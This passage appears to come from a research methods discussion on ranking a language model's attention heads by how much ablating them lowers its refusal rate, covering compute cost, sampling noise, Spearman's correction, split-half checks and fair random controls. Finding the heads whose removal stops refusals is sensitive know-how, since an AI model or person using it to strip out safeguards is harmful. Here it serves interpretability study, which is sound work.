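The third ranking takes the most compute, because generating ten 200-token responses to each prompt for every head comes to about 410 million tokens. Testing only the top 100 heads from each of the other two rankings, plus 100 random heads from the rest, would reduce this. The random heads give an estimate of how many important heads both of those rankings miss. Testing only heads that score well on the first token would also take less compute, but it would exclude the heads that a first-token metric misses.

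Noise is the main obstacle to interpreting the third ranking. With 2,000 responses per head and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. Even if none of the 1,024 heads had any effect, the highest-ranked one would appear to lower the refusal rate by about 3.6 points by chance. Researchers should therefore measure the leading heads again with new samples before drawing conclusions about them. They should also fix the number of samples in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran extra repetitions where their first results were inconclusive, and they warn that this makes the eventual positive results weaker evidence.

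Splitting the prompts into two halves shows how much of a disagreement is noise. Let A₁ and A₂ be the first-token scores from the two halves, and G₁ and G₂ the scores from generated text. A standard correction, due to Charles Spearman, divides the correlation between the two kinds of score by how well each agrees with itself:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r(A_1, G_2)}{\sqrt{r(A_1, A_2)\; r(G_1, G_2)}}$$

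Correcting for noise means dividing the observed correlation between the two metrics by the square root of the product of their split-half correlations, which is only approximate for rank correlations. If the first-token scores correlate at 0.9 between halves and the generation scores at only 0.4, the divisor is 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.5 then corresponds to a true one of about 0.83, and most of the apparent disagreement is noise. If the generation scores also correlated at 0.9 between halves, the same 0.5 would correspond to 0.56, and the two metrics would really rank the heads differently. The overlap between the metrics' top-20 lists needs the same check. If the generation ranking shares only eight of its top 20 heads between halves, sharing seven with the first-token ranking is about as much overlap as can be expected.

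Rank correlations over all heads can also mislead because most heads have almost no effect on a given behaviour, so their order is arbitrary. The ablation curves are more informative about the top-ranked heads, provided the random controls are fair. Each control set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the set it is compared with, and should do similar damage to predictions on unrelated text. Several control sets are needed to show how much the results vary by chance. After each ablation, the model should also write something else of similar length, such as a summary, to check that refusals didn't fall just because the model can no longer write.

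If two rankings list different heads but give the same curve, the heads may be substitutes for one another. To check, a researcher can ablate the heads unique to each list separately, then together. If removing either group alone has little effect but removing both stops most refusals, each ranking found a different part of the same redundant mechanism. If removing the heads unique to the generation list is enough to stop refusals, while removing those unique to the first-token list changes only the opening words, the first-token metric has missed heads that the behaviour depends on.
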